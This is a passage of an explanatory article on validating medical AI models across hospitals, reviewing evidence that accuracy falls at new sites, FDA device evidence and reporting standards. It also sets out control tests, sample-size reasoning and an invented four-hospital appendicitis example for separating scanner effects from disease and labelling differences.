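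In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's scores, so they don't affect treatment and the results are a useful baseline for the period after launch. If accuracy then falls, the pattern of the fall can suggest a cause. Treatment prompted by the model should start affecting patients when the alerts go live, and only those above the alert threshold. A new scanner or laboratory test would usually affect patients both above and below the threshold.

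## Surveys of published validations and of approved devices

Systematic reviews collect many published tests, so they can estimate how often developers test models at sites that supplied no training data and how much accuracy the models usually lose there. Results from a single product or hospital don't show how common such losses are.

### External tests that were rare or not really external

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. For the final version, the reviewers read 320 papers from the first nine months of 2020 and excluded 258, mostly because the methods were too poorly documented to reproduce. Of the remaining 62, 48 tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data.

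Thirteen papers reported an external test, but in one of them the test set was a public collection that contained both training datasets. Such mistakes were easy to make because people combined public image collections and redistributed them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". Many of these images had also lost their original file headers, so researchers could not check whether a model's accuracy depended on the scanner.

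Sixteen of the 62 papers compared COVID-19 patients with a pneumonia collection that contained only children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children. The review also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from X-rays in public collections. A network could still identify an image's source with an AUC of at least 0.92 and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

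Roberts and colleagues judged none of the models they reviewed fit for clinical use. The work was done in a hurry at the start of a pandemic, so their review is a poor guide to the quality of medical AI in general.

### How much accuracy models lose

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected 83 studies, published between 2015 and April 2021, that tested a model externally. They compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

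If moving to new data made no difference, about 43 of the 86 algorithms would do worse by chance, so chance cannot explain why 70 did. But the new hospital may not be responsible for the whole loss. Developers often choose the version of a model that scores best on their own data, as in the schizophrenia study, which makes the internal result too high.

The external datasets were also usually smaller than the internal ones, so some of the largest falls in performance may be partly due to chance. Easy external data may have inflated other results. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes an example from the review that used a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasound images. Yu and colleagues also could not rule out publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish models that fail on external data, the typical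 loss is larger than the review reports.

A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller typical loss but had much less evidence. It found only six suitable studies of CT and MRI models, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Its reported fall in specificity of up to 24 percentage points comes from one model for neck fractures, whose specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients while its sensitivity stayed about the same. Among the three other models whose specificity could be compared, one lost one point and two improved.

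The loss of performance on outside data can vary widely even for one disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings, and a brain-scan model that still reached 0.957 at a centre with a different scanner.

Some reviews average internal and external results separately. In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, the average AUC was 0.86 internally and 0.84 externally, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, average sensitivity was 0.77 internally and 0.73 externally. The second review had 27 models with internal results and 16 with external ones, and the most common type of algorithm differed between the two groups, so its gap in sensitivity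 may partly reflect which models researchers chose to test externally.

### AI and clinicians where the model was built and elsewhere

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, surveyed models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. They started with 296,499 articles on AI published between 1998 and January 2024. Software narrowed these to 510 studies of such models, and the researchers checked its selection by hand. They excluded 339 studies that lacked the necessary data on patients or performance, which left 171 studies with 209,772 patients.

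The main measure was accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly. In each comparison, the AI and the clinicians had judged the same cases.

| Where the model was tested | AI | Clinicians | Difference (points) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 81.7% | 77.8% | +3.9 | below 0.001 |
| Country or city where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | +5.6 | below 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 | 0.45 |

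AI's advantage over clinicians disappeared outside the places where it was developed, but this doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate there. The p-value of 0.45 shows only that chance could easily produce a gap of 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result in lower-middle-income countries as "performance parity", although AI was 76.7% accurate there and clinicians 82.2%. This gap is almost as large as AI's lead where it was developed, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). Only about eight of the 164 studies that gave a location came from these countries, so the comparison could easily have missed a real disadvantage for AI.

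In the table, the clinicians' overall accuracy of 77.8% is higher than their accuracy in either of the two groups below it, which would be impossible if those groups together made up all the comparisons. Some studies must be missing from the split, or the averages must cover different sets of studies. The article's text does not give the number of studies in each group, so it is hard to tell how precise the 74.1% figure is.

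### What a split by country or city mixes together

Hospitals in the same city may have scanners from different manufacturers, and hospitals in different countries may have the same model. Patients, treatment and the rules for diagnosis can also differ between countries, so all five kinds of shift could help explain why the AI's accuracy was 8.8 points lower in other places.

Prevalence shift alone could produce a gap of about this size. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% everywhere would have an accuracy of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% where half the patients are ill, and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72% where a tenth are ill.

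The standard of care also affects the comparison with clinicians. Chen and colleagues point out that clinicians may be less accurate at hospitals with few specialists and heavy workloads. An AI could match these clinicians without being good enough to use safely.

The comparison is also weak because the two groups contain different studies, and so mostly different models and diseases. Suppose models for an easy task are 90% accurate everywhere and models for a hard task are 70% accurate everywhere. If eight of ten studies in the home cities concern the easy task, but only three of ten elsewhere do, average accuracy is 86% in the home cities and 76% elsewhere, a gap of 10 points even though no model has lost accuracy.

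The clinicians' results are a partial check on this problem. Their accuracy differed by only one point between the two groups, so the cases were probably about equally hard for people, though one group's cases may still have been harder for the AI. The studies also span more than two decades, and older models may be more common in one group.

Testing one model at two sites keeps the model and its task the same. Yu and colleagues compared each algorithm's own results across datasets, so their review is better evidence that models lose accuracy on new data, even though it is older and not limited to models in clinical use.

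### Evidence for devices approved in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with a summary document for each. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24%) had none. The summaries for the other 180 contained no information on whether a study had been done.

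Few of the 505 reported studies allow a hospital to judge how a device would perform on its own patients. Only 12 were randomised. Another 41 were prospective, meaning they followed patients from the start of the study, and 193 used past data. The documents did not give the design of the remaining 259. They gave sensitivity for 183 devices and AUC for 82, often without clearly describing the patients.

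By then, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. A clinical study had been reported for 30% of the recalled devices and 57% of the others. Some recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI, since 29 of the 43 recalled devices included hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others. The difference in reported studies therefore may not mean that untested AI fails more often.

Information about test sites is even scarcer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised by 2023, but their documents gave site locations for only 127 (18%), with a median of four sites. Language models may soon make such surveys easier to update. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a model's count of test sites matched the human count for 82% of 130 devices.

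Published studies can add to what the FDA's documents contain. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found published external validations for 42% of 26 approved products. About two-thirds of the studies that described their scanners used only one type. The same paper cites a survey of radiology products in which only 25% of individual studies used several scanners. But when the surveyors combined all the studies of each product, most products had results from several scanners and sites. Looking at studies individually can therefore make a product seem less thoroughly tested than it is.

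In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that devices authorised by 5 December 2025 help patients.

| Public evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
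| Trial measured outcomes such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table of study designs lists four as retrospective. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and 23 took place only in the United States. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The title claims more than the method can support. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's documents, so they could have missed trials without a link, unregistered studies and manufacturers' private tests. This helps explain why they found only 34 trials when Windecker and colleagues had found 505 clinical studies among fewer devices. The two surveys counted different things, and neither shows that the remaining devices work badly.

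### Reporting standards and regulation

Two recent standards cover research on medical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, lists what researchers should report, including the number and location of the centres, the dates of data collection, differences between the development and test data, and any analysis of how performance varied between hospitals. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods may have biased its results and whether the results apply to their own patients. Roberts and colleagues used the original PROBAST and found a high risk of bias in at least one area in 55 of the 62 papers they reviewed.

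Better reporting would make it easier to see which sites and years a test covered, but researchers can follow both standards without separating the effect of the scanner from that of the patients. Reporting standards are also voluntary. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, cites average compliance of 63% with CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging.

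In the United States, 97% of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not necessarily require a new clinical trial. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies. According to the review of heart-scan AI, clearance does not certify that two devices will give comparable measurements.

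The FDA also has a procedure for planned changes to a model, and issued final guidance on it in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what their effects might be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can include support for a new scanner, but it does not control when a hospital upgrades its own imaging software, as happened in the British programme where the AI's recall rate tripled.

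Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers a device's whole life, including how manufacturers should describe their data and monitor performance after launch. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure AI performance in everyday use, but the request itself did not create new duties.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate their devices clinically and keep monitoring them after sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. The data used to train and test these systems must take account of the geographical area and setting where the systems will be used. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

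Evidence on European devices is harder to survey because, as Windecker and colleagues note, Europe has no dedicated public list like the FDA's. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) instead used an online register for *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, their review of 173 radiology products.

Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that existing rules do not require registered, prospective trials of patient outcomes across varied sites. They propose such a trial with at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared, preceded by a smaller prospective study. They call for separate results by sex, age, race and other patient characteristics, but not by scanner or software version. A device could therefore pass every stage without anyone learning how it performs on each type of equipment.

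### The missing cause

Surveys are useful for estimating how often models lose accuracy and how large the loss usually is, but they seldom identify its cause. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger loss and found none. However, the studies covered so many diseases, image types and performance measures that a real link would have been hard to detect, so scanners or patients may still make a difference.

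A model's AUC could fall by 0.08 at a new hospital because the images are sharper or because patients with and without the disease are harder to tell apart there. A review would record the same loss in either case, although the hospital might need to adjust its images in the first and might have nothing to fix in the second. A small loss can also be misleading, because a shortcut may work in both the internal and the external data, as DeGrave and colleagues warn.

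Reviewers could compare causes if the original studies reported results for each scanner and for similar patients at each site. Many papers lack even the basic information for this. Of the 37 deep-learning papers in the final COVID-19 review, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups, and 30 did not test their model's sensitivity or robustness.

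## How to design a validation that separates acquisition from disease

If a study records only a model's overall accuracy at each hospital, researchers cannot later explain why accuracy fell. To find the cause, they need comparisons that usually have to be arranged in advance, such as scans of the same patients on two machines.

### Decisions to make before the test

A validation plan should begin by stating which patients, devices and years the model will serve, because these determine which hospitals to test it on. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes a test on the 20 intensive-care hospitals, out of 206, whose average length of stay was furthest from the overall average. This is a useful stress test but, as the paper notes, it does not estimate how a model would perform at an average hospital. To estimate that, developers could pick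 test hospitals at random from those they hope to supply.

The developers should then freeze the model, the image processing and the operating threshold. If they keep choosing between versions after seeing test results, they will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an invented example with 50 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 86%. On 200 test cases, the best of the 50 would score about 91% by chance. The guide therefore recommends a test set that nobody opens until the final version is ready. The developers should also choose the main measure in advance, as Pritha and colleagues did in the liver audit before calculating it for any model.

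*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes testing a model on 1,357 consecutive surgical patients. The researchers did not retrain or adjust the model, and it made every prediction before the final diagnosis. Enrolling consecutive patients also kept them from leaving out difficult cases. But all the patients came from one centre, so the test cannot show how the model would perform with other equipment.

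The plan also needs a written rule for making the diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues report that seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. If each hospital uses its own readers, a difference in how they label cases can look like a failure of the model. Having one hospital's readers relabel a sample of another's cases would measure that difference.

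### Choosing patients and devices

The next step is to count the patients in every combination of site, device, period and disease status. Each device must have been used on both sick and healthy patients, or researchers cannot separate its effect from that of the disease. Any combination with no patients rules out a comparison, and counting at this stage lets researchers find these gaps while they can still address them. It also helps if two hospitals have the same scanner and one of them has a second make, because researchers can then compare the hospitals on the same scanner and the two scanners within one hospital.

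Even a full grid can mislead if a hospital sends its sickest patients to one machine. Staff could assign patients to whichever machine is free, or at least record why they chose a particular machine.

A small set of paired rescans then measures the effect of the device directly. It should include sick patients, because the mostly healthy travellers in earlier studies could not show how a scanner affects diseased tissue. The number of pairs needed depends on how much the difference between devices varies from patient to patient. If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, 25 pairs measure its average to within about 2 points.

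Before development starts, the team should set aside all data from at least one hospital and the latest period of data from every hospital. The team can then test the model separately at a familiar hospital in later years, at a new hospital in the same years, and at a new hospital in later years. If the team ran only the test at a new hospital in later years, it couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the change of hospital or the passage of time.

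### Measuring performance and acting on it

The main measure should compare patients only with others from the same site, so that a model cannot score higher by recognising the site. The validation should also report calibration and the share of patients flagged, because either can change while AUC stays the same.

Results should be reported separately for each hospital. In one of the validation guide's invented examples, each of three hospitals is left out of training in turn, and the model is 89%, 80% and 61% accurate on the hospital left out. Reporting only the 77% average would hide that the model is close to useless at the third hospital.

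From the start, each hospital should log the date of every change to scanners, software, laboratory tests, referral rules and diagnostic codes. A jump in alerts is much easier to explain if only one change was logged that week. For planned upgrades, staff can save some raw recordings to process with both the old and the new software.

A silent trial at the hospital then shows whether the software runs on live data, how many examinations it rejects and whether the threshold produces a manageable number of alerts. The British mammography trial had to raise its thresholds after two weeks because they produced too many alerts. The hospital should follow up a random sample of patients the model did not flag, because missed cases would otherwise count as healthy.

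Staff should agree in advance what they will do if performance changes. The right response depends on the cause:

- Recalibrate if the model ranks patients as well as before but its risks are too high or too low. The simplest method adds the same amount to every patient's risk on the log-odds scale. Doubling the odds, for example, turns a risk of 20% into 33% and a risk of 50% into 67%. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) reports calibration after this kind of shift at each site, estimated on some of the site's patients and checked on others.
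- Retrain if ranking within the hospital has worsened and the hospital has enough new cases to train on. The retrained model then needs a fresh test set.
- Withdraw the model, at least temporarily, if sensitivity falls below an agreed minimum or the number of alerts jumps and nobody can find the reason.

### Four control tests

Researchers can run several inexpensive checks on data they already have. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns models of brain-wave recordings, treats each check as evidence about only one alternative explanation, so passing one check does not rule out the other explanations.

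#### Predict the site from the data

Researchers train a separate model to identify the hospital or scanner. As with the tissue slides, success shows only that a shortcut is available to the diagnostic model. The separate model succeeds so often that this test rarely separates good diagnostic models from bad ones. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), a network identified which public collection a chest X-ray came from with 98.96% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed everything except the heart, lungs and nearby structures. If the separate model fails, the diagnostic model could still transfer badly because patients or labels differ.

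A more informative version changes the link between site and disease in the test set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the original test set, a balanced set in which the suspected shortcut carries no information about the disease, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images have combinations of shortcut and disease that were rare in training. A model that does well on the original set but badly on the inverted one probably relies on the shortcut.

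#### Test on the background alone

A model should do no better than guessing on parts of an image that contain no sign of disease. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a face recognition network that was trained on small patches of blank background and still identified the person in the photograph 87.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 3.6% of the time.

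Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tried this on the Spanish PadChest collection in *Mask of truth* (2024). Networks trained on X-rays with a box around the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only two of 35 abnormalities. When the researchers tested the networks trained on masked images on intact X-rays from the NIH, AUCs for all five conditions were between 0.51 and 0.63, which suggests that much of what these networks had learned was specific to the Spanish data.

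But the background can contain medical information. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam predicted fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.72, so some of the networks' success may reflect who the patients were. Removing only the lungs also leaves the heart in view, and in some kinds of image every part is relevant to the disease.

An AUC near 0.5 does not show that the model relies on signs of disease either. Sourget and colleagues removed the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, from photographs of the back of the eye, and networks could then barely detect the disease. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of a network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

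For hospital records, the equivalent is to remove measurements of the patient's body and keep only data on the care process. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites models, built on about 42.9 million hospital stays, that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. Such a model may be useful, but it partly predicts what doctors already suspect, and it may fail where doctors order tests differently.

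#### Compare healthy people across sites

If healthy people of the same age and sex get different scores at two hospitals, the disease cannot be the reason. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, matched 592 people by age and sex, half from each of two British brain-imaging studies. After careful processing, a classifier could still identify very accurately which study a scan came from. The cause was probably the scanner, but the studies may also have recruited people who differed in health or education. Equal average scores would show that neither the device nor the patient population shifts the average in healthy people, unless their effects cancelled out, but would not show whether the same is true for diseased tissue.

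#### Shuffle the labels within sites

In this test, researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the patients of each hospital, then retrain the model. Each hospital keeps its share of sick patients, but the images no longer match the diagnoses. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues shuffled diagnoses within groups of the same sex and similar age, using phone recordings of walking from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The AUC was above 0.81 with the true diagnoses and still about 0.7 after shuffling. When they first matched the patients and controls by age and sex, shuffling lowered it to chance level, 0.5, as it should.

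The researchers had hoped to use the shuffled AUC to measure how much age and sex contributed. A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues proved in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) that this overstates the contribution when the data also contain real signs of disease. For example, suppose the earlier hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each, of whom 40% and 10% are sick, the scanners are identical and the disease is always visible. A model that looks only for the disease still has a shuffled AUC of 0.56, because patients with visible disease come mostly from A, where the shuffled labels are also more often positive.

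The test is easier to interpret if researchers calculate the shuffled AUC within each hospital, where it should be 0.5. A clearly higher value means the diagnoses have leaked into some step of the processing. In the validation guide's example, a model appeared to predict random labels with 93.3% accuracy because the researchers had selected its inputs using the test patients' labels. When they selected the inputs using only the training patients, accuracy fell to 51.7%.

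A control can be faulty, so researchers should try it on data with a known answer. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) does this for a test meant to separate a shortcut based on age from a real biological link between ageing and disease. When the researchers planted a pure age shortcut in features from eye photographs, the test never indicated a biological link for one model, but for another it wrongly did so in three of six tries.

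### How many hospitals and how many patients

Differences between hospitals do not shrink when each hospital contributes more patients. The uncertainty of the average AUC is

√((between-hospital SD² + chance SD²) / number of hospitals)

where the chance SD describes the random error in one hospital's result. The table assumes that true AUCs average 0.85 and vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that half of the test patients are sick.

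| Design | Total patients | Uncertainty of the average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 500 patients each | 2,000 | 0.022 |
| 4 hospitals, 1,000 patients each | 4,000 | 0.021 |
| 10 hospitals, 200 patients each | 2,000 | 0.015 |

Doubling the number of patients at four hospitals barely reduces the uncertainty, while spreading the original 2,000 patients over ten hospitals reduces it by almost a third. According to the validation guide, ten thousand images from three centres still provide only three tests of whether a model works at a new centre. The prediction interval for the next hospital depends even more on the number of sites. Under the stricter formula in the three-site sepsis study, its multiplier falls from 12.7 with three hospitals to about 2.3 with ten.

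Each hospital still needs enough cases to reveal a local problem. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) derived the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases by testing six models on repeated samples from a large dataset. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) regard such rules as a starting point, because the number needed depends on the model and on what the researchers want to measure. The last two rows of the next table come from their example, a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital.

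| What the hospital wants to know | Patients needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, if about 30% | 1,000, with no diagnoses | ±3 percentage points |
| Sensitivity, if about 90% | 35 sick patients | ±10 percentage points |
| Sensitivity, if about 90% | 138 sick patients | ±5 percentage points |
| Ratio of actual to predicted cases | about 100 sick patients | ±20% |
| AUC, if about 0.77 | 347, of whom 149 deteriorate | ±0.05 |
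| Calibration slope | 949, of whom 408 deteriorate | ±0.15 |

Assessing calibration across the whole range of risk requires the most data. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100%, so a hospital with so few patients could easily recalibrate a model that didn't need it. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a requirement of 1,056 patients for the same COVID-19 model under slightly different assumptions, or 1,181 to be reasonably sure of reaching the desired precision.

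For AUC, researchers can estimate the number from a formula whose square root gives the standard error:

variance = AUC × (1 − AUC) × [(1 − AUC)/(2 − AUC) + AUC/(1 + AUC)] / [2 × patients × p × (1 − p)]

In this formula, p is the share of patients who have the disease, which was 43% in the COVID-19 example. If only 2% had the disease, the same precision would require about 4,300 patients, 86 of them with the disease. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a closed-form formula for the number of patients.

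### Should every hospital validate the model itself?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that hospitals should stop relying on tests done elsewhere and adopt recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it with data from the silent phase and repeat the tests for as long as the model stays in use. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that a few datasets cannot represent every hospital that will buy a product. Their main example is the Epic sepsis model. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. The company then said it would adapt a new version to each hospital.

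Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is permanently validated, and they recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards. But they want more external validation, at many hospitals, to measure how much performance varies. The disagreement is therefore over whether broad testing is worth doing in addition to local testing. In their preprint, Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation "may not even be necessary". The final version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, drops that phrase and calls external validation insufficient, which is much easier to defend.

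One argument for local validation is that some models depend on how a hospital works. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, a co-author of the proposal, says that models based on biology alone should work everywhere. A model that predicts readmission need not, because hospitals admit, test and discharge patients differently. Image models need a local check too, even though medical images show biology, because acquisition is part of how a hospital works. In the Swiss programme, mammograms from three makes of machine gave very different results.

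Evidence also supports developing and testing models across many hospitals. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found that cross-validation over many hospitals gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones. A model trained on many hospitals also performed well at a new hospital, even compared with a model retrained on that hospital's own data. However, all the data came from one research database, so hospitals with unrelated record systems may differ more.

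Local validation can also miss a model's reliance on how images were acquired. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among patients X-rayed on portable machines. A model retrained there could learn to recognise those machines, which would improve its score in tests at the same hospital until the hospital changed its equipment or practices. Comparing hospitals can reveal a scanner effect that a hospital with one scanner cannot detect in its own patients.

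A more basic problem for small hospitals is that they see too few cases. A hospital that sees 12 cases of a disease a year would need more than eight years to collect 100, and its equipment would probably change before then. Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data are useful for adapting a model. They recommend a pilot phase even if the model has already been tested on a similar population, since two hospitals with similar patients can have different equipment and procedures. That is a good reason to run a pilot, but 12 cases are still too few to measure sensitivity or calibration.

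A small hospital that cannot produce its own validation results could instead use results from elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) evaluates a model on the outside patients who most resemble those it will be used on. In its tests, prediction errors grew as patients became less similar, and looking only at similar patients could reverse the conclusion that the model transferred badly. Patients with similar recorded traits may still have been scanned on different equipment, so the hospital should also look for results from scanners of its own make and software version. It can then check locally the measures that need few or no cases, such as the share of patients flagged, the share of scans rejected, and the scores of the same recordings before and after an upgrade.

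### An invented example with four hospitals

In this invented example, a company wants to test its model for detecting appendicitis on abdominal CT scans at four hospitals over three years. A patient counts as having appendicitis if a pathologist confirms it after surgery, and as not having it if none appears within 90 days. The company reports patients treated only with antibiotics separately. Every scanner is used on patients with and without appendicitis.

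| Hospital | Scanner | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make A | Training | Test on later patients |
| 2 | Make A | Training | Test on later patients |
| 3 | Make B | Training | Test on later patients |
| 4 | Makes A and B | Test at a new hospital | Test at a new hospital on later patients |

The company trains the model, sets the threshold to give a sensitivity and specificity of about 90%, and then freezes the model and threshold. Leaving out each of the first three hospitals in turn gives AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95. A background test on the empty space around the body gives an AUC of 0.52. In year 3 the model runs silently on 400 patients at each hospital.

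| Hospital, year 3 | Flagged | Have appendicitis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Actual cases per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 90% | 90% | 0.95 | 100 |
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 90% | 75% | 0.92 | 81 |
| 3 | 41% | 39% | 90% | 90% | 0.95 | 117 |
| 4 | 27% | 25% | 78% | 90% | 0.88 | 111 |

The model flags 41% of patients at both hospital 2 and hospital 3, so the two look alike until the diagnoses arrive. The log records two possible causes: hospital 2 installed new reconstruction software at the start of the year, and hospital 3 began sending fewer low-risk patients for CT. The diagnoses then show more false alarms at hospital 2 and a higher rate of appendicitis among the patients scanned at hospital 3.

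Hospital 2 has saved the raw recordings of 60 patients with appendicitis and 60 without, and it reconstructs images from them with both versions of the software. The model flags 54 of the patients with appendicitis with either version, but it flags six of the patients without appendicitis with the old software and 15 with the new. The software therefore causes at least much of the change. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms but also miss some cases, because the model now ranks patients less well. The company adds images from the new software to the training data and tests the result on new patients. Hospital 3 only needs to recalibrate the predicted risks, and it can keep its threshold if staff can handle the extra alerts.

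Hospital 4 is harder to explain. Its sensitivity of 78% was measured on 100 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 69% to 85%. The measured sensitivity was equally low in years 1 and 2, which rules out a recent change, and it is the same on both makes of scanner. Perhaps patients there arrive earlier, with milder inflammation, or the pathologists count milder inflammation as appendicitis. Pathologists from hospital 1 re-examine the tissue and reject 16 of the 100 diagnoses. The model had flagged only two of those 16. By hospital 1's definition, the model found 76 of 84 cases, or 90%, so the difference comes mainly from how the two hospitals define appendicitis. Doctors still have to decide which definition is better for patients.

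If the re-examination had confirmed every diagnosis, milder disease would have been the leading explanation, but a scanning practice used on both machines, such as the timing of the contrast dye, could also have made inflamed tissue harder to see. The last table lists these and other patterns and marks the ambiguous ones.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Ambiguous? | What would help to settle it |
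|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients or recordings get different scores on two devices, by more than repeat scans on one device differ | Acquisition | No | – |
| Disease and alerts both become more common, while sensitivity, specificity and AUC hold steady | Prevalence | No, if the diagnostic rule is unchanged | – |
| Performance falls at a new hospital, but the fall disappears among patients of similar age, sex and referral route | Population | Partly, if those patients also share a device | Comparing similar patients on each device |
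| Performance falls, then recovers when the original readers relabel the cases | Annotation | No | – |
| Sensitivity falls, although relabelling changes nothing and paired rescans of sick patients agree | Manifestation | Partly, because the rescans may share a setting or miss some kinds of patient | Independent evidence of stage, variant or treatment |
| Sensitivity falls and specificity holds steady, with no relabelling or rescans | Manifestation, annotation, or an acquisition effect on diseased tissue | **Yes** | Relabelling and paired rescans of sick patients |
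| Alerts increase and diagnoses are not yet available | Prevalence, acquisition, population or manifestation | **Yes** | Diagnoses for flagged and unflagged patients, and the change log |
| Healthy people of similar age and sex get different scores at two hospitals | Acquisition or population | **Yes** | Paired rescans |
| AUC falls at a new hospital and nothing else is known | Any cause except a pure change in prevalence | **Yes** | Results by device, patient type and diagnostic rule |
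| All sick patients used one device and all healthy patients another | Acquisition or the disease itself | **Yes**, whatever the number of patients | Sick and healthy patients on both devices |
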